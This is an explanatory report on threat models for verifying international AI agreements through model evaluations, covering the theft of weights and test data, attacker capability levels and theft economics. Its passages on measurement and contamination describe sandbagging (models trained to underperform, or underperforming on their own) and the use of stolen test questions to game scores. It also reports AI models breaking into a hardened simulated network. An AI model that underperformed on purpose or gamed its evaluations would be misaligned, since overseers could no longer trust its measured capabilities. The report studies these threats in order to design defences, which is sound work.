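# Threat models for verifying AI agreements: what a well-resourced adversary could steal from an AI evaluation

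## What an evaluation under an AI agreement involves

When states or companies agree on limits for artificial intelligence, each side wants to check that the other keeps to them. One way is to test the other side's models, which involves secret material from both sides. The model's owner brings the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has code to run them has the model. The tester brings the evaluation data, meaning the prompts, reference answers, grading code and test records. Either side may try to steal what the other has brought. Modest precautions may be enough between two companies with a contract that a court can enforce, but they may not be enough between rival states. The test's designers therefore need to decide in advance which thieves and which attacks they have to stop.

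### Why states would test each other's models

This kind of checking is called verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They compare the absence of verification to the prisoner's dilemma. Two states may both prefer that neither races ahead, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they can't reach a deal that both want. Better verification can make that deal possible. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more arms control options realistic, and Harack and colleagues credit them with helping to make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

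The temptation to break an AI agreement could be large, because the developer of a more capable model collects the benefits while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how the governments of the United States and China could each check that the other was following a bilateral agreement.

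The easiest option is for each side to test its own models and report the results. Scher and Thiergart think states could set this up in under a year, but that on its own it provides "very little confidence". Spying helps somewhat, because satellites and intelligence services can find data centres, and a very capable model in wide use might be detectable from its effects on the economy. But a state could also use its best model quietly, for cyber operations or for building the next model, and outsiders might see little of either. An agreement could also cap the computing power used in training. Such a cap is easier to define than a limit on what models can do, but computing power is only a proxy for capability, and Scher and Thiergart regard evaluations as the more direct measure of how fast capabilities are advancing.

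So there is a case for outside testing. The tested side almost certainly has to take part, since somebody has to supply the model, but the testing should not depend on that side being honest.

### From the arrival of the model to the score

An evaluation has three roles. The developer owns the model; under a treaty, this is a company or the state behind it. The evaluator owns the test material and runs the test to check compliance. The host physically holds the computers on which the evaluation runs, and may be the developer, the evaluator or a third party. Harack and colleagues use the terms Prover, for the party that tries to show compliance, and Verifier, for the party that judges the evidence. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is the developer in some tests and the evaluator in others.

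Suppose two states agree to notify each other before releasing any model that can solve more than 40 of 200 hard computer-intrusion problems. The evaluator has written the 200 problems and kept them secret. Before any transfer, the two sides agree on which model to test, how many attempts it gets at each problem, and what information may leave the room at the end.

The developer then encrypts the weights and the code that runs them, and sends both to the host's computers. Somebody checks that the files are the ones the developer declared. The machine decrypts the weights and loads them into memory, then loads the evaluator's problems. The model writes its answers, and the grading code compares them with the reference answers and produces a score, say 37. The host releases the score to both sides and wipes the machines.

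On ordinary computers, the processor has to work on readable weights and prompts, so both secrets sit unencrypted in equipment that the host controls while the test runs. A developer acting as host would hold the evaluator's test problems, and an evaluator acting as host would hold the developer's weights. With a neutral host, neither side has to trust its rival, but both have to trust the host. The log of the model's answers poses a similar but smaller risk, since it records the evaluator's questions alongside a sample of what the developer's model can do.

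### The right model, kept secret, properly tested

Scher and Thiergart set three requirements for an evaluation under an international agreement. The model on the test machine must be the model of interest, such as the one the developer deploys. Both sides must be able to protect their sensitive information. And the test must measure the property the agreement is about.

An inspector can check that the deployed system is the one that was tested by comparing hashes, the standard tool for this. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The comparison is reliable only if both hashes are genuine, so Scher and Thiergart propose that the chip sign them with a secret key. They also propose running both the test and the deployment in enclaves, protected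 areas of a chip that hide data from the machine's operator.

But developers often modify a model after outside testers have seen it, and an exact match between the tested and released models then fails for innocent reasons. Tamper-resistant records of each change could show that the released model is a close descendant of the tested one. If the released model is open to outside users, the evaluator can also repeat some of the test on it and compare the results. None of these checks rules out a second, stronger model that the developer never declared, so Scher and Thiergart rely on intelligence services to detect one.

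Measurement is harder, because a low score may mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluator failed to draw it out. The developer may have trained the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a model might also underperform without anyone asking it to. A test can also miss whole categories of risk, or risks that appear only once the model interacts with the world.

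These requirements conflict, mostly because better evidence of a model's identity and better measurements of it tend to require access that exposes more of the developer's secrets. To find out whether a model is holding back, an evaluator may want to fine-tune it (train it a little further) or examine its internal workings while it answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the evaluator's procedure has to operate on them directly, and internal measurements reveal far more about the model than a score does. Proving identity can be just as intrusive. One way to confirm where a set of weights came from is to repeat parts of the training run, which requires the developer to hand over the model's architecture, training settings and data.

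Tight security has drawbacks. Scher and Thiergart consider holding the test in a mutually trusted data centre, which both sides believe will not leak their secrets, but they warn that it may then be difficult to ensure that the model brought there is the correct one. The test software poses a similar problem. A careful developer will want to read every line of code that runs next to its weights, but the evaluator's grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. This suggests a sensible division, in which the infrastructure is open to inspection and the test questions stay secret, but it works only to the extent that the two can be separated.

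Keeping the questions secret does help measurement, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to answer them correctly or to fail them, and the score then means very little.

Harack and colleagues call the wider problem the transparency-security tradeoff. A state could demonstrate compliance by being open, but it fears that the same openness would make it less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Scher and Thiergart are less worried about security, which they describe as a set of mostly narrow technical problems, than about measurement, which they describe as a long scientific effort. That ranking depends on the hardware, however, and they are unsure how hard it would be for a state to subvert existing chips. They expect that if the chips have flaws nobody can repair, it could take several years to establish with high confidence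 even the basic guarantees that the right model is being evaluated and that nothing leaks.

### Threat models, theft and cheating

How much security is enough depends on who it has to stop. A threat model specifies what to protect, from whom, and which attacks the protection must withstand.

A testing arrangement that two companies find adequate can become inadequate when two hostile governments adopt it, because they face different threats. A teacher, for example, might lock a spelling test in her desk drawer to keep the questions secret until nine the next morning. Pupils might try the drawer at lunchtime or hang around the photocopier. Those attacks are in scope, and the lock and a little care deal with them. The caretaker has a master key, but she trusts him, and a burglary seems unlikely. Both threats are out of scope, so she has no defence against them and claims none. If the same test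 decided who got into university, parents might offer the caretaker money. The drawer would be as secure as before, but the teacher's threat model would no longer fit the situation.

The exam also shows the difference between theft and cheating. A pupil who photographs the questions steals secret information. If the pupil instead sends an older sister to sit the exam, nothing is stolen, but the teacher gets a false result. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator could steal the weights by copying them, and the developer could steal the prompts in the same way. The developer could also cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it deploys. An evaluator could cheat by rigging the grading so that a compliant rival appears to break the rules, and a host could alter the score.

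Theft and cheating are best treated separately because they require different defences and do different damage. Encryption protects weights from theft but does not show that they are the right weights. A hash shows that they are, but does not prevent theft. If the two sides doubt a test result, they can repeat the test, but nobody can recall a copied file. The threats do overlap, because stealing the evaluator's questions makes it possible to cheat on a later test.

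### Where practice stands in late 2026

Outside testing of AI models already happens, but between parties who broadly cooperate. Scher and Thiergart (2024) observed that external evaluations relied almost entirely on trust that developers were not acting adversarially. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using deep but secure access to confidential information, so that companies no longer assess themselves. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the upper two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A test between rival states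 would need assurance close to the highest level.

In the United States, AI companies have begun to commit publicly to such audits. On 29 September 2026 technology executives signed an accord at the White House. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Deadlines followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Unlike these auditors,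 a treaty inspector would have to judge whether the designers had kept a promise to a rival.

The United States and China are holding talks, but they have no treaty that would let either test the other's models. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. The article, an opinion piece, proposes that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The incident channel relies on self-reporting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not specify who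 would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this source is weak support for such a major claim.

Proposals for verification come from outside the two governments. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. They sort the methods into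 oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Harack and colleagues estimate that rules about computations in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after roughly five years of serious effort.

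## Listing the secrets and what each theft would cost

A threat model starts with a list of what needs protecting. Weights and evaluation data obviously belong on it, but an evaluation also exposes the code and methods behind the model, hazardous material in some of the test questions, and the detailed results. Each theft would harm the owner in a different way, and some of the losses would be permanent.

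An illustrative example, used from here on, shows how large these assets could be. The developer's model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each taking up one byte, so the weights fill 1 terabyte. The evaluator has 10,000 secret prompts of about 500 tokens each. A token is a word or part of one and averages about four characters in English, so the prompts total roughly 20 megabytes, small enough to email. The weights are 50,000 times larger and would take far longer to copy out through the same leak.

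A data thief copies the material and leaves the original in place, so the owner may learn of the theft only if a log records the copying or the thief later uses the material where others can see it.

| Asset | Owner | Who would want it | Would the owner notice? | Could the owner repair the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Rival states, competitors, criminals | Only if the copying leaves a trace | No, but the copy loses value within months |
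| Inference code and training methods | Developer | Anyone able to train large models | Rarely | No, though others may find the same method |
| Test prompts and answers | Evaluator | The developer under test | Perhaps, from odd scores | Yes, by writing new questions |
| Weapons-related content | Evaluator | Weapons programmes, terrorists | Rarely | No |
| Detailed results | Depends on the agreement | Rivals, and attackers of the model | Rarely | Partly, by fixing the model |

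### Weights and how fast they lose value

A thief who has the weight file can run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any research, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. The thief still needs chips and working code. Fine-tuning may also strip out the developer's safeguards, and the thief can use the private copy to practise attacks on a system that the victim is still using.

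Developers guard model weights closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just so the evaluator could keep its benchmark secret.

The value of the theft depends on what the thief could have got for free. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the score of each major open-weight release. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

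The lag at launch is the more useful number for a thief. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its first day would have had about two months before an equally high-scoring model became free to download. The lag varies widely between models. Raschka puts it at 95 days for the earlier Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

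So stolen weights of a released model are worth perhaps two to six months' head start, though this may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the public tests.

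Unreleased models are probably worth more to a thief. Raschka compares released models, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An agreement that requires testing before release would bring these private models into the test room. If a developer finishes a model four months before releasing it (an arbitrary figure), a thief at the evaluation gains those four months on top of the usual lag.

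A state gains less from the theft if its own developers are close behind, since they may have unreleased models too. But gaining a few months could still matter a lot to a state that wants to use the model for cyber operations or to build the next one.

### Code and methods

The evaluation requires the inference code, which runs the model, but it requires the training methods only if the evaluator wants to repeat part of the training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group both under "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

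Stolen weights give the thief one model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The RAND report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who stole it before publication could have made each of its own models much more usable, though the theft alone would not have given it a model to deploy.

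Stealing a training method only helps a thief with enough chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang could do little with a training recipe except sell it. A rival state with its own AI industry could use it immediately, so treaty evaluations must be designed to guard against that kind of thief. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that verifying an agreement through extensive openness could speed up technology transfer between competing states.

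Methods are also hard to protect because many can be described in a few words. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An inspector who reads the inference code can still remember a good idea after the test machines are wiped.

If one side hides its code, the other has to run software it can't read next to its own secret prompts. Trask and colleagues ran into this when they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with an outside evaluator. Rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts alone would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluator agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it, which a hostile government might well refuse to do.

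Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such insights, six of which apply only to insights. They then define five insight security levels, each meant to stop a different class of attacker, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At the second level, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal classification and a programme against insider threats, and staff start to notice the constraints. The fourth requires cryptographic separation between projects, shielded rooms and strict travel rules. At the fifth, vetted staff work on the most protected insights only in isolated facilities, where they may have to live.

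The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, who considered human intelligence (bribes, planted employees, careless talk) the most serious threat. The levels add to the protections for weights, and under the RAND report a company can protect its weights at level four and its methods at level two. That looks risky once foreign inspectors spend time around the developer's engineers and code, though it might be sensible in ordinary business. It is also hard to see how an inspector from a rival state could enter a level-five facility.

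If a method leaks, the developer may never know for sure. A rival that starts using the same technique may have discovered it independently, which happens often enough that some advantages last only weeks, though others last for years.

### Test questions, and how theft becomes cheating

The evaluator owns the prompts and reference answers, and the developer under test has the most to gain from stealing them. The developer may not need to steal the prompts, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary online interface sends every prompt in readable form and then has to trust the developer's promise not to keep them.

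Researchers call it contamination when those prompts end up in the model's training data. Most of the evidence concerns accidents. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 openly available models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. It checked whether each model predicted the original problems better than reworded versions, which would suggest that the model had trained on the originals. About half of the models appeared to have trained on the benchmarks' practice problems. Developers may legitimately do that, though few had documented it. The paper found less evidence of training on the test problems, but one model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued every sampled passage of 25 problems in the MATH test set.

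Xu and colleagues could only infer what other people's models had been trained on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, so that they could control the amount of contamination. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training text. The test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens.

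With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to those that had trained on none. At about 100 copies, which make up about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to the maximum. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero. The models had memorised the solutions without learning mathematics they could apply to the altered problems.

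The model in the running example is nearly 3,000 times larger than the largest of these, so the threshold of 100 copies may not apply to it. In the same experiments, further training on fresh text diluted the effect. But a developer who wanted to cheat could also do so later in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters with and without half the questions from six benchmarks. It averaged 47.2% with them and 38.4% without them. They also found that methods for detecting contamination often fail on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

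Contamination also affects the largest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the task's wording, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The contamination could have happened without anyone cheating, because developers commonly train models on the public code the tasks came from.

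These studies are about scores that come out too high, which matters if an agreement requires a model to pass a test, such as one that checks whether it refuses dangerous requests. If an agreement instead restricts dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score. In the earlier example of 200 computer-intrusion problems, the developer could avoid notifying its rival if its model solved 40 or fewer.

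Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to models trained to underperform "a very difficult open problem." Stolen questions would plausibly make this kind of training easier, since the developer could train the model to fail on those questions and leave its abilities intact elsewhere. None of the contamination experiments above tested this, so it remains a guess, but a threat model ought to include it. The evaluator would get a wrong result even with the right model, a matching hash, an untouched machine and honest grading.

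An evaluator who suspects theft can compare scores on the old questions with scores on new or reworded ones. A large gap in either direction would be a warning sign. Holding some questions back helps with this comparison. Trask and colleagues drew their prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed.

The evaluator can also repair the loss by replacing the questions, but good questions take a lot of work to produce. To build its programming benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, about 5,000 reviews in total, and kept 500. Even so, a later audit of 138 tasks that a model had often failed found serious flaws in 59% of them. At the same rate, replacing all 10,000 prompts in the running example would take about 100,000 reviews, though many kinds of question are easier to check than a programming task. OpenAI still recommends privately written tests.

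### Dangerous content inside the tests

An evaluator can replace stolen questions and measure again, but cannot take back hazardous information that has already leaked. The reserve prompts in the Gemini test covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, and cyberattacks. Their suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and even the working groups that had defined the hazards did not have broad access to the prompts.

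Theft of the reference answers may do more harm than theft of the prompts. To grade a model's answer about making a nerve agent, the evaluator needs a correct answer to compare it with, and that correct answer would help anyone who wants to make the nerve agent. The model's own answers may be hazardous for the same reason. The harm falls mostly on the public, and the thief doesn't need the whole 20 megabytes, since a single prompt in the running example is about 2 kilobytes.

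A nuclear-armed rival would learn little from stealing basic questions about nuclear weapons, but a terrorist group could find them if the rival stored them carelessly. More advanced questions could show the rival what the evaluator's own weapons scientists know.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) gives some idea of how AI developers handle this material among themselves. The Forum, an industry body, sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers: public, trusted networks, and private disclosure only. Private datasets belong in the third. The Forum says that even a broad finding, normally public, may be too sensitive if it confirms a specific new biological threat. Guidelines like these assume that the people on the private list can be trusted. Under a treaty, the developer would be working for a rival state, so negotiators would have to decide whether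 it may see hazardous questions at all.

### Detailed results

A single score reveals little, but a record of 10,000 questions and answers shows where the model is strong, where it fails and which dangerous requests get past its safeguards. A competitor could use the record to see where its own model is ahead, and an attacker could use it to decide what to try first. The record combines the evaluator's questions with the answers from the developer's model, so both have some claim to it, and an agreement should settle in advance who receives what.

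Even a summary of an evaluation can give an attacker a place to start, though it also helps others judge risk. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, reported that snapshots of a model regularly steered hazardous queries towards safer answers, but that the model had blind spots on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. It also said it had not systematically tested how easily a user could get round the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reserves specific model vulnerabilities for private disclosure.

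The developer can repair some of this damage by fixing the weaknesses, but that changes the weights, so the two sides may have to test the model again. If the thief also has the weights, the stolen copy will still have the weaknesses.

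## Setting the adversary's skill, money and time

A good enough thief could probably steal any of these secrets, so whoever writes the threat model has to decide how much skill, money and time to assume the thief has. Underestimating the thief leaves the weights exposed, but overestimating may rule out every protocol, in which case the two states don't test each other's models at all.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

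Scher and Thiergart take their scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examines how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their models. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and defined five levels of operational capacity (OC) for attackers. It also defined five matching security levels (SL), so a system at SL3, for example, should withstand attackers at OC3.

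| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with broad security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
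| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people from the same range of professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels describe operations, so one intelligence agency may run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. Its team also has skills years ahead of what is publicly known and can use infrastructure and access that its state has built over decades.

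Few states could often pay for a billion-dollar operation. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which is less than one such operation would cost. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. According to RAND, even the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently.

The scale has barely changed since 2024. A June 2024 revision added acknowledgements, formatting corrections and some appendix material. The later RAND report on algorithmic insights still uses five operational capacities, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses SL5 as the standard for a facility that could protect models from the most advanced states.

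The estimates are least certain at the top of the scale, which matters most for a treaty. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each level of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states. They disagreed especially about side channels (signals such as timing or power use that give secrets away) and about whether states have large stocks of zero-days (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about). RAND suspects its estimates for states may be too low, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

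Another reason to treat OC5 as a minimum is that RAND mostly assumes a foreign state is trying to get in from outside without being noticed. In a treaty evaluation, the rival may be the host and have the weights on its own computers. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets, and a developer that sends its model to a hostile host is in a similar position.

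### The adversary in three verification reports

Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine that states at OC5, the most advanced level, are trying to get round each verification mechanism and have physical access to the AI chips. They also assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on subverting verification. Spending that much on subversion would exceed RAND's limit for a single OC5 operation and roughly match what the Pentagon allocated to all its cyber operations in 2020.

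They justify the choice by how much a state could gain from breaking an agreement. They also warn against treating the habits of AI companies as technical limits. A state that wants to hide a training run may pay for a slower or more wasteful method that a company might avoid to save money.

Assuming a state adversary makes Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell what a data centre is doing from its power consumption, since a state could disguise the pattern. They think inspectors may need to watch even fairly small sites, because a state could split a forbidden training run among many of them. They also think existing chips are probably insecure against such an adversary, partly because the chips don't appear to have been tested extremely rigorously.

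They want defences to increase the resources this adversary needs for a violation by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Their example is a forbidden training run that takes more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years, which would effectively prevent it.

A hundredfold delay may do much less against theft. If a thief could copy the weights in an hour, the delay would make copying take about four days. The copy would still be worth having, since a stolen model may give its new owner a lead of some months. The designers need to compare how long the whole theft would take with how long the secret stays valuable.

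In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define their adversary by its intentions. They want verification to work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance" while protecting models, data and code from theft. Their subject is the use of thousands of AI chips for months on end, and evaluations are one part of it. They find that states could eventually become confident in each other's compliance by combining six largely independent kinds of evidence. But they expect states to be able to get round the methods based on chips and attached devices until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance sooner, though Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices the cheating state needs and how loyal they are.

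The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues is deliberately pessimistic, in a different way. It makes four assumptions about how hard verification will be:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres and lose little efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of computing power may yield much more capable models.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
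- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Harack and colleagues still find many agreements verifiable. States could pool AI resources for a shared goal and verify the arrangement today. They could also share knowledge of AI risks, or specialised chips, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. A joint system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies isn't verifiable now but might be after five years of serious effort. Verification prospects are worst for AI-enabled weapons, and would remain limited even after five years of work.

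This finding is encouraging, but it doesn't answer Scher and Thiergart's question. The four assumptions cover technology and politics, but not the budget of a state trying to break into the verification equipment. A state could also verify a resource pool without handing its best model to a rival. Rules on computations in data centres are closer to a model evaluation, but for these, one of the Oxford report's schemes would need new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. The positive finding depends on somebody building both and on both resisting attack.

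### When theft pays

What a state can do is one question, and what it would find worth doing is another. A thief who weighs gains against losses will attack when

p × V > C + q × P

where V is the value of the secret to the thief, p the chance that the theft succeeds, C the cost of the attack, q the chance that the victim detects it and identifies the thief, and P the penalty that follows.

Suppose two evaluators consider stealing the one-terabyte model from the running example. One works for a competing company and the other for a rival state. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

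| | Competing company | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights to the thief (V) | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of the attack (C) | $10 million | $100 million |
| Chance of detection (q) | 50% | 20% |
| Penalty if caught (P) | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected gain (p × V) | $50 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected loss (C + q × P) | $1.01 billion | $300 million |

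The company would be foolish to attempt the theft, mainly because a court could award damages and customers might leave. The state would make a net gain of $1.2 billion on average. No court can make it pay damages, and the victim's main options are sanctions and leaving the agreement. The same protocol therefore deters the company but leaves the state with an incentive to steal, even if the two are equally skilled.

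Better detection wouldn't stop this state. Even if the victim were certain to catch it, the expected loss would rise to only $1.1 billion, which is less than the expected gain. A larger penalty would deter it, but at a 20% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed $7 billion. A state that values the agreement highly might face a penalty of that size, because getting caught would end the agreement.

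The designers can also make the theft harder. With everything else unchanged, it stops being profitable once the chance of success falls below 6% or the attack costs more than $1.3 billion. Aiming to raise the cost by orders of magnitude is appealing partly because the designers would then not need good estimates of the chances or the penalty, which are hard to get. If the defences multiplied the cost by 100, the attack would cost $10 billion, twice what the weights are worth, and the state would lose money even if it were certain to succeed and go undetected.

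That conclusion depends on the starting cost. RAND points out that analysts often price an attack from scratch, for example by estimating the cost of finding a new flaw in a web browser. A state that already has the tools and staff pays only for using them once more. If the attack in the example really cost $10 million, multiplying that by 100 would give $1 billion. The expected loss would then be $1.2 billion, and the theft would still pay.

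Repeated evaluations raise the risk of theft. An agreement might require ten evaluations over several years. If the thief has a 6% chance of success at each one, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 46%. At those odds the theft is no longer worthwhile on average, but some states might gamble anyway, so a developer would be unwise to feel safe.

V is the hardest number to estimate. Reported training costs are one starting point. RAND cites $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from the early 2020s. But a model's training cost may be far below what a few months' lead is worth to a military. For the evaluator's test questions, V would be the value of a false result, which could be as much as the value of deploying a model that the agreement would otherwise restrict.

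### Does an OC5 adversary make every protocol hopeless?

Assuming the worst about the adversary may seem self-defeating. RAND's list of organisations that were severely breached despite heavy spending on security includes several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. A test room that two rivals set up together seems unlikely to be more secure. If no protocol can satisfy a threat model, designers can't use it to choose between protocols. A state that never wanted inspections may also use it as a respectable reason to refuse them.

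Scher and Thiergart reply that measures which fall short of their hundredfold target can still be useful, especially in combination. In the theft calculation, for example, suppose the designers add two barriers and the rival state has a 40% chance of getting past each. One barrier would cut its chance of success from 30% to 12%, and the theft would still be worth attempting. Both together would cut it to 4.8%, below the 6% needed to make the theft worthwhile.

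The calculation is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If both rely on the same chip, one flaw in it may defeat both, leaving the attacker's chance of success at 12%. An OC5 team is likely to look for such a flaw, because it has 1,000 people and several years to study the whole system. Designers should therefore check what the defences have in common before treating them as independent.

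Stacking weak, independent checks probably works better against cheating than against theft. If a state hides a forbidden model, every inspection is another chance to catch it, whereas a thief needs to succeed only once. Such checks may therefore be acceptable for catching a false declaration even when they would be too risky as the only protection for model weights.

An evaluation is also easier to isolate than the commercial services RAND considered in 2024. RAND assumed that most models have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A test machine serves no customers, so the host can disconnect it from the internet. RAND's later design for SL5 data centres involves limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be easier to accept for a two-week test than for a business.

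Designers might also set the adversary's level separately for each asset. Since states rarely mount OC5 operations, they are likely to save them for the most valuable targets, such as the weights of a new, unreleased model. An older model that open-weight developers have nearly matched is worth less, so planning for OC4 might be enough. But the designers may misjudge what the rival values. They also have to set the level before the test, and a state can make an asset a top priority afterwards.

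For some assets, there may still be no available protocol that is good enough. The developer can then keep the secret out of the test, for example by refusing to hand over its training methods, but both sides will have to accept a less informative evaluation.

### How AI changes the price of an attack

RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars, but AI models can now do some of the work of skilled attackers much faster and more cheaply. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed.

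Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, which had a weak path for the models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It imitated a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows environments for corporate work, management and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that automatically looked for attacks on each machine.

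Each model started on a computer with network access but no login for the company's systems. AISI gave it only the goal of obtaining the password hash of the main administrator account in the research environment. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on these systems an attacker can use it to take control. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

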